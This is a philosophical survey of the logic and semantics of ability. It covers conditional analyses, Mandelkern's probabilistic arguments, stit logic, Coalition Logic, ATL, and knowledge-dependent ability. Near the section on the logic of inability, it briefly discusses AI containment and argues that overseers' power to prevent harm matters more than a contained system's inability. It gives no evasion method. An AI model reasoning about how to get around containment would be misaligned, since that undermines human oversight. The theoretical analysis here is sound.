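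Santorio thinks the presupposition is that the result depends on the subject, which isn't exactly control. Suppose that Ben is a mediocre darts player, but a magician will guide his dart to the target whatever he does. Ben is certain to hit it, yet "Ben is able to hit the target" doesn't sound true. Santorio explains this by saying that the result doesn't depend on Ben. This kind of dependence doesn't require an agent, so the account also covers "This algorithm is able to approximate the solutions of these equations".

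On Boylan's version, "S can do A" is true if some available action would settle that S does A, and false if every available action would settle that S doesn't. Otherwise it has no determinate truth value. Before the bad player throws, no action available to him settles which region he will hit, so for each region it is indeterminate whether he can hit it. Once he has hit region 212,000, it is settled that he did, and it becomes true that he was able to.

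### The chance that Susie can hit the bullseye

Mandelkern thinks that intuitions about who can do what have led to deadlock, and asks instead how probable it is that someone can do something. Suppose Susie will throw a dart at three o'clock, and she hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Mandelkern says the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye at three is 0.1%. If a pianist called Ludwig has a 20% chance of playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata without an error if he tries, the chance that he can do so is also 20%. If Ginger makes 10% of her basketball free throws, the chance that she can make one right now is 10%.

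We know that Susie has no real control over whether she hits the bullseye. If control were part of the truth conditions, we should therefore be certain that she won't be able to hit it, and the chance that she can would be zero. A threshold gives the same result, because we know that she falls below it. If control were a presupposition, asking for the chance that Susie can hit the bullseye should sound confused, like asking for the chance that Liam will miss another rent payment when he has never missed one. But the question sounds fine. The existential analysis also gives the wrong result, because we are sure that there is a possible world where she hits the bullseye, so the chance that she can should be close to 100%.

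Perhaps people take the question to be whether Susie will hit the bullseye, which also has a probability of 0.1%. Mandelkern replies with cases in which the two probabilities differ. If there is a 50% chance that Susie will throw, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it stays at 0.1%. If the coach has a 20% chance of sending Ginger on, the chance that she will make a free throw is 2%, but the chance that she can make one is still 10%. Hindi and French have verb forms that distinguish "was able to" from "managed to", and speakers of both languages gave Mandelkern the same pair of answers about a past game.

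In all of these cases, the probability that S can do A equals the probability that S does A given that S tries:

Pr(S can do A) = Pr(S does A | S tries to do A)

The chance that S both tries and succeeds is this number multiplied by the chance that S tries, so it never exceeds this number. Success would explain why, because a claim is at least as probable as any claim that implies it. The pattern doesn't prove Success, since the probabilities could follow it without the implication, but Success is a simple explanation. The pattern also supports some kind of conditional analysis, since "if Susie tries, she'll hit it" seems to have a probability of 0.1% too. This support depends on having the right theory of conditionals. On David Lewis's theory, "if I toss this coin, it will land heads" would be certainly false for a fair coin, because tossing it doesn't guarantee heads.

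The equation has exceptions. In the miswired lift, the chance that Susie goes to the second floor if she tries to is zero, but she can certainly get there. The act conditional analysis explains this, but it also predicts some probabilities that nobody seems to report. Suppose Ann has two shuffled packs and may draw one card from either, without looking. If her available actions are drawing from the first pack, drawing from the second and not drawing, the chance that at least one of them would give her a club is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16. Asked for the chance that she can draw a club, people say 1/4, or perhaps 1 if they think of each card as a separate option. Mandelkern suspects the problem lies in how we judge probabilities of complicated conditionals, but regards it as a puzzle.

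The evidence is fairly thin, consisting of Mandelkern's own judgements, informal polling and a few informants, and the argument assumes that the judgements are rational. A defender of control could say that people are bad at probability, but when people neglect how rare a disease is in interpreting a test result, we can show them the mistake and they correct it. Nobody has found a similar way to persuade people to lower their estimate from 0.1% to zero. The argument also doesn't depend on the numbers, since it is enough that Susie might be able to hit the bullseye.

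Another reply, from Schwarz in *Ability, control, and chance*, is that "able" has a second, stronger reading, that only this reading requires control, and that the control is a matter of what the agent knows. Mandelkern answers that if such a reading existed, we should be able to hear "There's no chance at all that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye, but she might hit one" as coherent, but that we can't.

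I think Boylan's version gives the defender more room. Boylan compares ability claims to predictions. If a ruler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight at sea tomorrow, many philosophers would say that "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is not yet true or false, though we still give it a probability of one half. So perhaps it is indeterminate whether Susie can hit the bullseye, and 0.1% is the chance it will turn out that she could. This would account for the numbers, but it concedes a lot, because a lucky throw would make it true afterwards that she was able to hit the bullseye. Mandelkern accepts that general abilities very plausibly involve control, and that we may often need to know that someone has control before we can say she is able to do something. The remaining dispute is whether control is part of what "able" means on a single occasion.

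### Obstacles, potentialities and options

Some philosophers have changed the terms of the analysis or given up on reducing ability to anything else. David Lewis was working on a new theory shortly before he died in 2001. Lewis's *Outline of "Nihil Obstat"*, dated 20 January of that year, contains no clause about what the agent would do if she tried:

S is able to do A if and only if, for some basic action, doing it would be doing A, and there is no obstacle to S's doing it.

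An obstacle is a "robust preventer", something that stops S from acting and would still stop her if things were slightly different. Larry's phobia is an obstacle because small changes wouldn't remove it. According to Kearl and Wallace, Lewis thought that preferences are obstacles only when the reasons strongly favor one option. "I can't, I'd go to jail" may therefore be true, but a person who narrowly prefers one ice cream to another can still order the other. Lewis also seems not to have counted bad luck as an obstacle, so Susie may count as able on his view.

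Lewis wanted to show that we can often do otherwise even if determinism is true. Schwarz notes in *Lewis's Nihil Obstat* that Lewis's account covers only intentional actions, not abilities like regrowing injured skin. Kirschbaum (2025), in *Nihil Obstat*, develops the account as a description of how people judge abilities. On this version, being able to perform a basic action means that one might perform it, in some suitably restricted sense of "might". Kearl and Wallace think Lewis's account has the same gap as the act conditional analysis. It explains Jones's ability to make a shot by the fact that nothing robustly prevents him from deciding to move his arms in a certain way, but that fact seems insufficient to explain his ability to decide.

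Vetter takes abilities to be a kind of potentiality, a property of things and people that she regards as more fundamental than facts about other possible worlds. Unlike a disposition such as fragility, a potentiality involves no trigger, so Vetter doesn't need trying, or anything else, to be the trigger for an ability. Potentialities also come in degrees. Vetter says that she and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder all have the potentiality to wash their hands every five minutes, but that she has it to a much lower degree. She also has the ability to do it, though she lacks the urge. A difficulty is that Vetter's potentialities obey both of the laws that Kenny thought ability breaks, so if Kenny was right about the cards, something other than potentiality has to explain why.

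Maier explains general abilities in terms of specific ones, starting with options, which are the actions open to an agent at a time. Maier denies that we can analyse this openness in terms of possible worlds. The account doesn't presuppose that people could have tried to do something else, so it doesn't settle whether determinism would reduce everyone's options to one. Neither taking a red sweet nor trying to take one is among Larry's options. But if openness has no further analysis, Maier can't use such an analysis to explain why a phobia removes an option and a mild dislike doesn't.

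## Logics of seeing to it that something happens

Maier starts from the options open to an agent and doesn't try to analyse them further. Logics of "seeing to it that" (stit) also start from options, but they specify exactly how an agent's options relate to what happens and to other agents' options. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the stit operator in 1988, and Ming Xu and John Horty helped develop the theory. The operator turns a sentence into a claim about agency. For example, "Ann closes the door" becomes "Ann sees to it that the door is closed".

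Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces this idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. The dominant approach when Belnap was writing, which owes most to Davidson, treats actions as events. Belnap objects that events, unlike sentences, have no negations, so it is hard to see what "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" or "she could have done otherwise" would be about. A stit ("sees to it that") sentence can go inside "not", "possibly" or another stit sentence.

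### Moments, histories and choices

Stit models represent time as a tree of moments that branches only towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, including both past and future. Several histories usually pass through one moment, because more than one future is still open.

Suppose that two agents are about to act at the same time. Agent 1 can set a switch up or down, or she can leave the power off. Agent 2 can set a second switch up or down. If the power is on, a light comes on, which is green if the switches match and red if they don't. Six histories pass through the moment m at which they act:

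| | Agent 2 sets his switch up | Agent 2 sets his switch down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sets her switch up | h1: green | h2: red |
| Agent 1 sets her switch down | h3: red | h4: green |
| Agent 1 leaves the power off | h5: dark | h6: dark |

A choice is a set of histories. Each row of the table is one of agent 1's choices, and each column is one of agent 2's. Agent 1 narrows the future to h1 or h2 by setting her switch up, but she doesn't determine which of the two occurs. An agent's choices partition the histories through the moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice.

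The first of two further conditions is that an agent can't choose between histories that have not yet divided. Suppose h1 splits an hour later, depending on whether agent 2 goes home or stays. Agent 1 can't now choose one continuation over the other, because they are still the same course of events when the light comes on.

The other condition is the independence of agents. Whichever choice we pick for each agent, at least one history must belong to all the choices picked. In the table, every row crosses every column. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, illustrate how this can fail with two people in front of a narrow door. Each can go through if the other does nothing, but they can't both go through at once. Herzig and colleagues suggest that independence is reasonable if choices are decisions or attempts, but less so if they are completed actions.

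### What it takes to see to something

In these models, a sentence is true or false relative to a moment and a history. "The light will be green" is true at m on h1 and false at m on h2. □φ means that φ is true on every history through the moment, in which case φ is settled, and ◇φ means that φ is true on at least one. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, give the standard clause for agency, where Act(i, m, h) is the choice that agent i makes at m on h:

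[i stit]φ is true at m on h if and only if φ is true at m on every history in Act(i, m, h).

On h1, agent 1 sees to it that the light comes on, because her choice contains only h1 and h2 and the light comes on in both. She doesn't see to it that the light is green, although it is green on h1, because it isn't green on h2. Agent 2 doesn't see to it either, because his choice contains h3, where the light isn't green. Only their two choices together guarantee that the light is green.

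Logicians call this operator the Chellas stit, after Brian Chellas, who had proposed a similar one in 1969. It has the consequence that everyone sees to whatever is settled. On h1, for instance, both agents see to it that two and two make four, and that the sun rose this morning. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, acknowledged that his own operator had this consequence and found it hard to believe. The deliberative stit, which Horty and Belnap (1995) studied in *The deliberative stit*, removes it by adding that things could have gone otherwise:

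[i dstit]φ is true if and only if [i stit]φ is true and φ is not settled.

Agent 1 still sees to it that the light comes on, because it stays off on h5 and h6. If she could not leave the power off, the light would come on whatever anyone did, and neither agent would see to it in the deliberative sense.

If I see to something in the Chellas sense, I also see to everything that follows from it. The added condition blocks this inference for the deliberative stit, and an example of Belnap's suggests that it should be blocked. If a nurse bandages an injured man, she sees to it that an injured man is bandaged. It follows that someone is injured, but she doesn't see to that, because it was settled before she arrived.

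Refraining is also different from merely not doing. To refrain from seeing to φ is to see to it that one doesn't see to φ. On h5, agent 1 refrains from turning on the light, because she could have turned it on and her choice guarantees that she doesn't. Agent 2 doesn't turn it on either, but he doesn't refrain, because he couldn't have turned it on.

Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the achievement stit, attributes a present result to a past choice. "Agent 1 sees to it that the light is on" is true at a given moment if an earlier choice by agent 1 guaranteed that the light would be on by then, and the light might otherwise have been off.

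### Ability as possibly seeing to it

Horty and Belnap proposed that an agent is able to bring about φ if it is possible that she sees to it that φ:

◇[i stit]φ

This is true if at least one of her choices contains only histories where φ is true. We can check agent 1's abilities by going through the rows:

1. The light is green or red on every history in the first row, so she can ensure that it is green or red.
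2. The first row contains h2 and the second contains h3, where the light is red. In the third row it is dark. So she can't ensure that it is green.
3. The first row contains h1 and the second contains h4, where the light is green, and again the third doesn't help. So she can't ensure that it is red.

The principle about "or" therefore fails for agent 1's ability, as it does for Leo's with his pack of cards. The definition has the same form as Brown's, with the agent's choices as the accessible sets. It also agrees with Kenny about luck, since the light is green on h1 even though agent 1 couldn't have ensured that. The two switches are a counterexample to the claim by Herzig and colleagues that stit ability is a normal diamond and so conflicts with Kenny's requirements. Whoever sees to something is able to see to it, but this is weaker than saying that whoever succeeds is able to succeed.

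With the deliberative stit, the definition also handles Kenny's example of the President, which was a problem for Brown. Nobody can see to it that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed, because that is settled. But if Ginger will eat another cookie whatever she chooses, the deliberative version implies that she isn't able to eat one, although she is about to.

Independence limits what agents can do to each other. If agent 1 can ensure that the light stays dark, agent 2 can't also be able to ensure that it comes on, since their two choices would then have no history in common. Similarly, agent 1 can't see to it that agent 2 sees to it that agent 2's switch is up, because every choice of agent 1's shares a history with agent 2's choice to set the switch down. In general, one agent can make another see to an outcome at the same moment only if that outcome was already settled. Herzig and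 colleagues admit that this is unfortunate from a common-sense point of view, though it suits game theory. An agent's action now can still leave others fewer choices later, for example if the agent bolts a door.

Philosophers who think that ability is compatible with determinism will object to the tree itself. If only one history passed through each moment, nobody could do anything except what she does, and Ann couldn't have gone out last night. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, accepts this and assumes that free agents need an undetermined future. The definition also leaves out what agents know, so it implies that Maisy can open the safe.

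### Coalition Logic

Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic is about what groups can guarantee in a single step. A model has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent, and each complete combination of actions leads from a given state to one next state. If C is a group of agents, or coalition, then:

⟨C⟩φ is true at a state if and only if C has a joint action that leads to a state where φ is true, whatever the other agents do.

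Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, used the logic to study voting procedures, among other things. In addition to ordinary propositional logic, it has five main principles, where N is the group of all agents and ∅ is the empty group:

1. ¬⟨C⟩⊥. No coalition can ensure a contradiction.
2. ⟨C⟩⊤. Every coalition can ensure a tautology.
3. ⟨C⟩(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨C⟩φ. A coalition that can ensure two things together can ensure either of them.
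4. (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common. Separate coalitions can combine their powers.
5. ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨N⟩φ. The empty coalition can ensure only what will happen whatever anyone does. So if it can't ensure that φ is false, some combination of actions makes φ true, and all the agents together can choose it.

Agent 1 can ensure that the light comes on, and agent 2 can ensure that his switch is up, so by the fourth principle they can together ensure both.

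Coalition Logic isn't normal. If we read ⟨C⟩ as a kind of box, the law of K would be:

⟨C⟩(φ → ψ) → (⟨C⟩φ → ⟨C⟩ψ)

Agent 1 is a counterexample. She can ensure that the light comes on, by setting her switch up. She can ensure that if the light comes on then it is green, by leaving the power off. But she can't ensure that it is green. The two guarantees require different actions, and she can't perform both. Reading ⟨C⟩ as a diamond doesn't help, because the principle about "or" would then have to hold. Pauly notes that one-player games do give a normal modal logic. If agent 1 controlled both switches, each of her actions would have exactly one result, so she could ensure anything that could happen.

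Agents 1 and 2 can ensure green together by both setting their switches up. Setting both down also works, so if they can't communicate, one may choose up while the other chooses down. Hawke points out in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that Coalition Logic seems to assume perfectly reliable communication and so avoids this problem. We should therefore take ⟨{1, 2}⟩green to mean only that a successful joint action exists, whether or not the agents would find it.

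Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue that the models make three other assumptions that are too strong: that every coalition always has an available joint action, that separate coalitions can always combine their actions, and that everyone's actions together determine a single outcome. The narrow door is a problem for the second assumption, and a light with an unreliable bulb is a problem for the third. Stit theory shares the second assumption, called independence, but it allows several histories to remain open after everyone has chosen.

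### Strategies over time

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), developed by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, extends this to longer courses of action. A strategy specifies what an agent does in each situation that may arise. ATL can express that a coalition has a strategy that guarantees φ in the next state, at some future time, or at all times from now on, whatever the others do. In the version with full information, agents know the current state, but not what others are about to do.

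Suppose agent 2 sets his switch once and it then jams, while agent 1 can reset hers every minute. She can't ensure that the light is green in the first minute, but she can ensure that it is green by the second minute. She sets her switch up and, if the light is red, sets it down. In ATL, she can make the light green eventually because she can act now so that either it is green or she will be able to make it green from there. Coalition Logic describes each step, and ATL adds an operator for the whole sequence.

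If agent 2 could also reset his switch every minute, she would have no strategy that guarantees the light is ever green, because he might happen to choose the opposite setting every time. She could still keep it dark forever by never turning on the power.

Stit theory can express these abilities too. Herzig and colleagues report that "possibly, i sees to it that φ is true at the next moment" matches ability in Coalition Logic. For ATL, we need a version of stit in which agents choose whole strategies instead of single actions.

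### The logic of inability

*A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) adds an operator for what coalitions can't ensure. The operator is the negation of ⟨C⟩φ, so it doesn't let us express anything new, but Wang argues that inability deserves study in its own right, much as ignorance does.

If one side can't ensure an outcome, it doesn't follow that the other side can prevent it. In the switches example, agent 1 can't ensure green, because agent 2 could choose down if she chooses up, and up if she chooses down. But agent 2 can't ensure that the light isn't green, since that would require one setting that works against all her actions, and whichever setting he chooses, she might choose the same one. Wang proves the general point with the game of matching pennies, which has the same structure.

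Some of Wang's other results are also easy to get backwards. If a coalition can't ensure something, neither can any smaller group within it. The converse fails because agents 1 and 2 can ensure green together, though neither can alone. Similarly, agent 2 can't ensure that the light comes on, so he can't ensure that it comes on green. The converse fails here too, since agent 1 can't ensure green but can ensure that the light comes on.

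Being unable to do something is different from not being disposed to do it. Suppose agent 1 is afraid of the dark and would never leave the power off. She can still keep the light off, because the third row of the table is still one of her choices. If an electrician wires the power permanently on, that row disappears and she no longer can. Someone who only saw her turn on the light every evening couldn't tell whether she was afraid or unable. But if she lost her fear, she might leave the power off in the original room, and she still couldn't in the rewired one. The logic represents the rewiring but not the fear. It also takes the list of choices as given, so it doesn't determine whether a phobia as severe as Larry's removes a choice or leaves it in place.

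Wang claims that inability is the substance of safety guarantees in artificial intelligence, because we can trust a containment mechanism precisely when the contained system is unable to get around it. This is partly right, since if a system could cause harm but isn't inclined to, we are relying on its inclinations not changing. However, Wang's operator is too weak to express what we want from containment. Suppose that a green light opens a sluice and floods a village. Agent 1 is unable, in Wang's sense, to ensure the flood, but if she sets her switch up and agent 2 happens to do the same, the village floods. Wang accepts that inability in this sense isn't a complete safety guarantee, because harm may still occur.

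It also matters who has which switch. If agent 2 is the system we want to contain and agent 1 is the overseer, the system can't ensure a flood, and the overseer can prevent one by leaving the power off. If we swap the roles, the system still can't ensure a flood, but the overseer can no longer prevent one. The system's inability to ensure a flood therefore can't be what makes the first arrangement safer. A better requirement is that the overseers can ensure that no harm occurs. By the principle about combining powers, this implies that the system can't ensure harm. However, the overseers' power guarantees that no harm occurs only if they use it. To rule out harm whatever anyone does, we would need ⟨∅⟩¬harm, which means that no combination of actions leads to harm.

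The same problem affects Wang's example of a strategy-proof voting rule, under which a voter never gains by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other voters do. Under many rules that are not strategy-proof, a voter can't guarantee a gain from lying but could sometimes get one. Also, some assurances of safety aren't about inability, as when we rely on a surgeon not being disposed to kill her patient, though she is able to.

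### Guarantees and fallible agents

Stit ability requires a guarantee, and in real life hardly anything is guaranteed. An expert darts player has no choice that contains only histories where she hits the bullseye, so in the stit sense she is unable to hit it, just as a beginner is. Brown's theory faced the same objection over the surgeon's occasional failures. Herzig and colleagues say that logicians have not yet found a satisfactory way to formalise Kenny's sense of ability, in which an able person usually succeeds under normal conditions. Mandelkern and colleagues describe ability more cautiously, as a guarantee "or something close to it".

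Agent 1 seems able to turn on the light only because the example leaves so much out. If we add to each of the first two rows a history in which the bulb burns out, she loses that ability. She also loses it if agent 2 has a third option, smashing the bulb, even if he would never consider it. Because independence lets every agent make any of his choices, other people's good character makes no difference to what she is able to do.

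An obvious remedy is to require only that the probability of φ, given a choice, reach some threshold, rather than that φ be true on every history in that choice. Suppose that the threshold is 80% and that agent 2 sets his switch up 90% of the time. Agent 1 can then make the light green by setting hers up. If he sets his up only half the time, she can make the light neither green nor red, but she can still ensure that it is one or the other. So the principle about "or" still fails, as Kenny wanted, and the expert darts player again counts as having her ability.

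In 2011, Jan Broersen proposed a stit logic in which an agent sees to something with at least a certain chance of success. The probabilities represent her beliefs about what the other agents will choose. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) instead uses beliefs to work out what agents ought to do and when to excuse them for not doing it.

A threshold weakens the logic of action, however. In ordinary stit, if an agent sees to it that φ and sees to it that ψ, then she sees to it that both are true. With a threshold, this can fail. If an archer has an independent 85% chance of hitting each of two targets, she passes the 80% threshold for each, but her chance of hitting both is only about 72%. An agent can also see to something that doesn't happen, unless we separately require that it happen. And if the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, an overconfident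 beginner may count as able to hit the bullseye. Objective chances would avoid that result, but they would not solve Mandelkern's puzzle about the chance that Susie can hit the bullseye.

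## Being able without knowing which action works

Stit logic's definition of ability leaves out what Maisy knows, so it implies that she is able to open the safe. Duijf and colleagues call this causal ability. An agent has causal ability if some available action guarantees the outcome, and epistemic ability if there is an available action that she knows guarantees it. In their example, someone has to pick one card from a full pack lying face down. She has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds because she can pick any card, but she lacks the epistemic ability because she doesn't know which card is the queen.

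In Kenny's card example, if the order of the pack is already fixed when Leo draws, he has the causal ability to draw a red card but does not know which cards are red. In the dartboard version, however, Mary could not hit the top half at will even if she knew everything about the board.

### The effective and the transparent "can"

Schwarz thinks that "can" has a reading for each kind of ability. The weaker reading is hard to hear in Maisy's case because it is trivial, since almost anybody can turn a dial. It is easier to hear if we suppose that Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. Charley can then play Eddie's favourite piece in the weaker sense, which not many people could, but he can't in the stronger sense, because if Eddie asked for his favourite piece, Charley wouldn't know what to play.

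Schwarz's definitions refer to an agent's volitional state, which is roughly what she intends to do. An act is under her volitional control if some available change in that state would cause her to perform it. A change may be unavailable because of a severe phobia, for example. The two readings are then:

S can do A *effectively* if and only if some available change in S's volitional state would cause S to do A.

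If A is under S's volitional control, then S can do A *transparently* if and only if some available change in her volitional state would cause her to do A, and she knows that it would.

Maisy can open the safe in the effective sense, because intending to dial 448-961-5237 would cause her to open it, but not in the transparent sense, because she doesn't know which intention would do that.

The proviso is needed for Dotty, who wrongly believes that the only door is locked. She doesn't know that deciding to open it would work, but she knows that it would work if opening it is in her power. So she can open it transparently, which seems right, since her belief that she can't is false. Now suppose there are three doors. Dotty thinks they are all locked, but one isn't, and if she tries a locked one, an alarm goes off and the unlocked one locks too. Even if someone told her that she could leave,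 she wouldn't know which door to try, so she could leave only by luck.

Schwarz uses advice to connect the transparent reading with "ought". Saying that someone ought to do something is closely related to saying that it would be appropriate to advise her to do it. If you knew the combination, you could sensibly advise Maisy to dial 448-961-5237, and given all the facts, that may be what she ought to do. But advising her to open the safe would be useless, because she wouldn't know how to follow the advice. One could insist that Maisy has a duty to open the safe but that nobody should blame her for failing. Schwarz replies that much of the account would still hold as a claim about "can" and blame.

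The source of the knowledge also matters. Suppose that whenever a brain scanner detects that Maisy intends to dial the right number, it alerts her that she is about to open the safe. She would then open it knowingly, but the scanner doesn't make her any more able to open it. Schwarz's final version therefore requires that the decision itself justify her in believing she will succeed, again with the proviso for Dotty.

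### Knowing that some action works

We can write the contrast as a difference in the order of two expressions, "she knows that" and "there is an action". With K for "Maisy knows that" and ∃a for "there is an action a":

K∃a (a opens the safe)

∃a K (a opens the safe)

The upper formula is true and the lower one is false, because Maisy knows that some number opens the safe but there is no number that she knows to be the right one. Philosophers call the knowledge in the upper formula *de dicto* and the knowledge in the lower one *de re*.

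Even an agent with only two options may be able to bring about a result without knowing which option works. *Knowing How to Play* (Herzig and Troquard 2006) describes a blind man who can flip a light switch or leave it alone, but doesn't know whether the light is on. He knows that one of these actions guarantees that the light will be on afterwards, but he doesn't know which.

Stit logic has no variables for actions, so it has to express the difference with operators:

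K◇[i stit]φ: the agent knows that it is possible for her to see to it that φ.

◇K[i stit]φ: it is possible that the agent knowingly sees to it that φ.

The lower formula looks like a good definition of epistemic ability. If Maisy dialled the right number by luck, she would see to it that the safe opened, but not knowingly.

### Betting on a hidden coin

Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, argue that neither formula works. They compare two games in which a dealer puts a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and Ann bets on which it is. She can see the coin in only one of the games. She has a winning bet in both, but she has the epistemic ability to win only when she can see the coin.

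The formula K◇[Ann stit]win is true in both games, because Ann knows that one of the two bets wins whichever side of the coin is up. So it doesn't distinguish the games.

More surprisingly, ◇K[Ann stit]win is false in both, because in Horty and Pacuit's models an agent's information never rules out any history through the present moment. Suppose Ann sees that the coin is heads up and bets heads. She loses on the history where she bets tails. That history passes through the same moment, so her information doesn't rule it out, and she therefore doesn't know that she is winning.

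Horty and Pacuit's remedy is to add action types. Since each action in an ordinary stit model belongs to a single moment, betting heads when the coin is heads up and betting heads when it is tails up are two different actions, and nothing in the model connects them. Horty and Pacuit give both the same label, such as "bet heads", and introduce a new operator:

[i kstit]φ is true at m on h if and only if, at every moment that i can't distinguish from m, φ is true on every history where i performs the type of action that she performs at m on h.

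Epistemic ability is then ◇[i kstit]φ. If Ann sees that the coin is heads up, the type "bet heads" wins at the only moment compatible with her information. If she can't see the coin, two moments are compatible with her information, and each type of bet loses at one of them.

Duijf and colleagues reply that the models caused the problem. If an agent can't rule out any history through the present moment, she never knows anything about what she is doing, which is hard to believe when she has just bet on heads. They change only the agent's information in the models. Two moment–history pairs are now indistinguishable for Ann if and only if they were indistinguishable before and she performs the same type of action on both. When she bets heads, she can therefore rule out the histories where she bets tails, and ◇K[Ann stit]win gives the right answers.

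| Formula | Ann sees the coin | The coin is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ◇[Ann stit]win | true | true |
| K◇[Ann stit]win | true | true |
| ◇K[Ann stit]win, original models | false | false |
| ◇[Ann kstit]win | true | false |
| ◇K[Ann stit]win, rebuilt models | true | false |

They also prove that [i kstit]φ is true in the original model exactly when K[i stit]φ is true in the rebuilt one, for any model that meets Horty and Pacuit's conditions and any φ in ordinary stit logic without knowledge operators.

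The theorem shows that the logical language doesn't need an operator for action types. We may still need the types themselves, because the method for rebuilding a model uses their labels to decide what the agent can tell apart. Duijf and colleagues say the labels were never informative, since giving two actions the same label doesn't explain what they have in common. That is fair, but anyone who builds a model without labels still has to decide that betting heads is the same from Ann's point of view whichever way up the coin is.

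Horty and Pacuit require that the same types of action be available at moments the agent can't tell apart, so she can't be unsure what her options are. The rebuilt models inherit a version of this condition and imply that an agent knows nothing about the present course of events beyond what her own action guarantees. She couldn't know, for instance, that a sensible opponent will avoid a ridiculous move. Duijf and colleagues can drop these conditions, but they leave open whether ◇K[i stit]φ would then still express epistemic ability.

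### What Ann ought to bet

The hidden coin is also a problem for theories of what agents ought to do. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca 2018) discusses a version in which Ann wins €10 if she bets correctly and nothing if she doesn't. On Horty's earlier theory, she ought to bring about whatever her best actions guarantee, given which side of the coin is actually up. Her best action is to bet heads if the coin is heads up and tails if it is tails up. Either way she ought to win, and she knows this, but she can't knowingly win.

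If Ann can also take €5 for not betting, the theory implies that she knows she ought to gamble, because whichever way up the coin is, one of the bets is worth more than €5. This is bad advice for someone who can't see the coin, because she would be risking the €5 on a blind bet that, with a fair coin, is worth only €5 on average.

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca add a subjective "ought" that compares actions in every situation the agent can't rule out. Betting heads is better than not betting if the coin is heads up and worse if it is tails up, and the reverse is true of betting tails. No action is better than another in both cases, so it isn't true that Ann subjectively ought to gamble. In their logic, an agent can knowingly do whatever she subjectively ought to do, which is close to Schwarz's view of "ought" and transparent ability.

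### Strategies that an agent can follow

The same problem arises in ATL, where agents have strategies for a whole series of situations. In an example from Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, a banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and walks away. A robber then types one digit. If it is right, the safe opens, and if it is wrong, the vault door closes and traps him. The vault looks the same to him whatever the code is. There are four strategies for what to type:

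| Strategy | Code is 0 | Code is 1 | Same action in both states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type the digit that matches the code | safe opens | safe opens | no |
| Type 0 | safe opens | trapped | yes |
| Type 1 | trapped | safe opens | yes |
| Type the other digit | trapped | trapped | no |

The strategy in the top row always wins, so in ordinary ATL the robber is able to open the safe. But he can't follow this strategy, because he would need to know the code to know which action it requires. Adding only a knowledge operator makes the problem worse, because the logic then implies that he knows he is able to open the safe.

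Logicians therefore require strategies to be *uniform*, meaning that the agent takes the same action in states it can't tell apart. Game theorists do the same for games with hidden information. Only "type 0" and "type 1" are uniform, and each fails for one of the codes. So before the banker sets the code, the robber has a winning strategy, but not a uniform one.

A uniform strategy can still respond to what the agent learns. If Herzig and Troquard's blind man can tell whether the bulb is on by touching it, he can touch it first and then flip the switch only if the light is off.

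Uniformity isn't enough. Suppose the banker has set a five-digit code, 23087, and gone to lunch. "Type 23087 whatever happens" is a uniform strategy that will open the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind will work, but he doesn't know which one, so he is in Maisy's position. The strategy must also succeed from every state he can't distinguish from the actual one. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) separates three conditions: that a successful uniform strategy exists, that the agent knows one exists, and that there is one the agent knows to be successful. The robber meets the first two conditions but not the third.

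The person who knows the strategy need not be the one who carries it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to work out a production plan, which its own staff then follow. A gang of robbers who can talk beforehand can pool their information to find a strategy. If they can't talk beforehand, each of them must identify the same winning strategy, know that the others can identify it too, know that they all know this, and so on.

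Uniform strategies are also harder to find. With full information, we can choose the best action in each state separately, and the time needed to check whether a group has a winning strategy grows only in proportion to the number of transitions in the model. A uniform strategy must choose the same action in every state that looks the same to the agent, which makes the problem much harder in theory. *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* presents an algorithm that searches through the possible strategies.

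### Is knowledge part of what "can" means?

People naturally answer "no" when asked whether Maisy can open the safe, and this is the best evidence that knowledge is part of the meaning of "can". Schwarz points out that if speakers merely implied the knowledge condition, we wouldn't expect it to affect questions.

The condition also concerns what Maisy knows, not what the speakers take for granted. "If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" sounds true even when nobody knows where the miners are. But "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" sounds as false as it did without the "if" clause. Schwarz uses this contrast to argue against Mandelkern and colleagues' suggestion that the two readings of "can" are like the objective and subjective readings of "ought".

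Schwarz holds that context restricts what counts as doing the act. If he is right, none of this requires a special meaning of "can". He imagines Tallulah, whose left arm is paralysed. She can lift it with her right hand, but we say that she can't move her left arm, because we have in mind moving it with its own muscles. In the same way, when we say that someone can't open the safe, we may have in mind opening it without relying on luck.

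It is unclear how context imposes this restriction, and Schwarz leaves the question open. If "open the safe" could itself mean opening it other than by luck, then "Maisy opened the safe" should have a reading on which it is false when she guessed the number, but it has no such reading. Schwarz also admits that the longer he thinks about sentences like "Maisy can open the safe", the more inclined he is to call them true.

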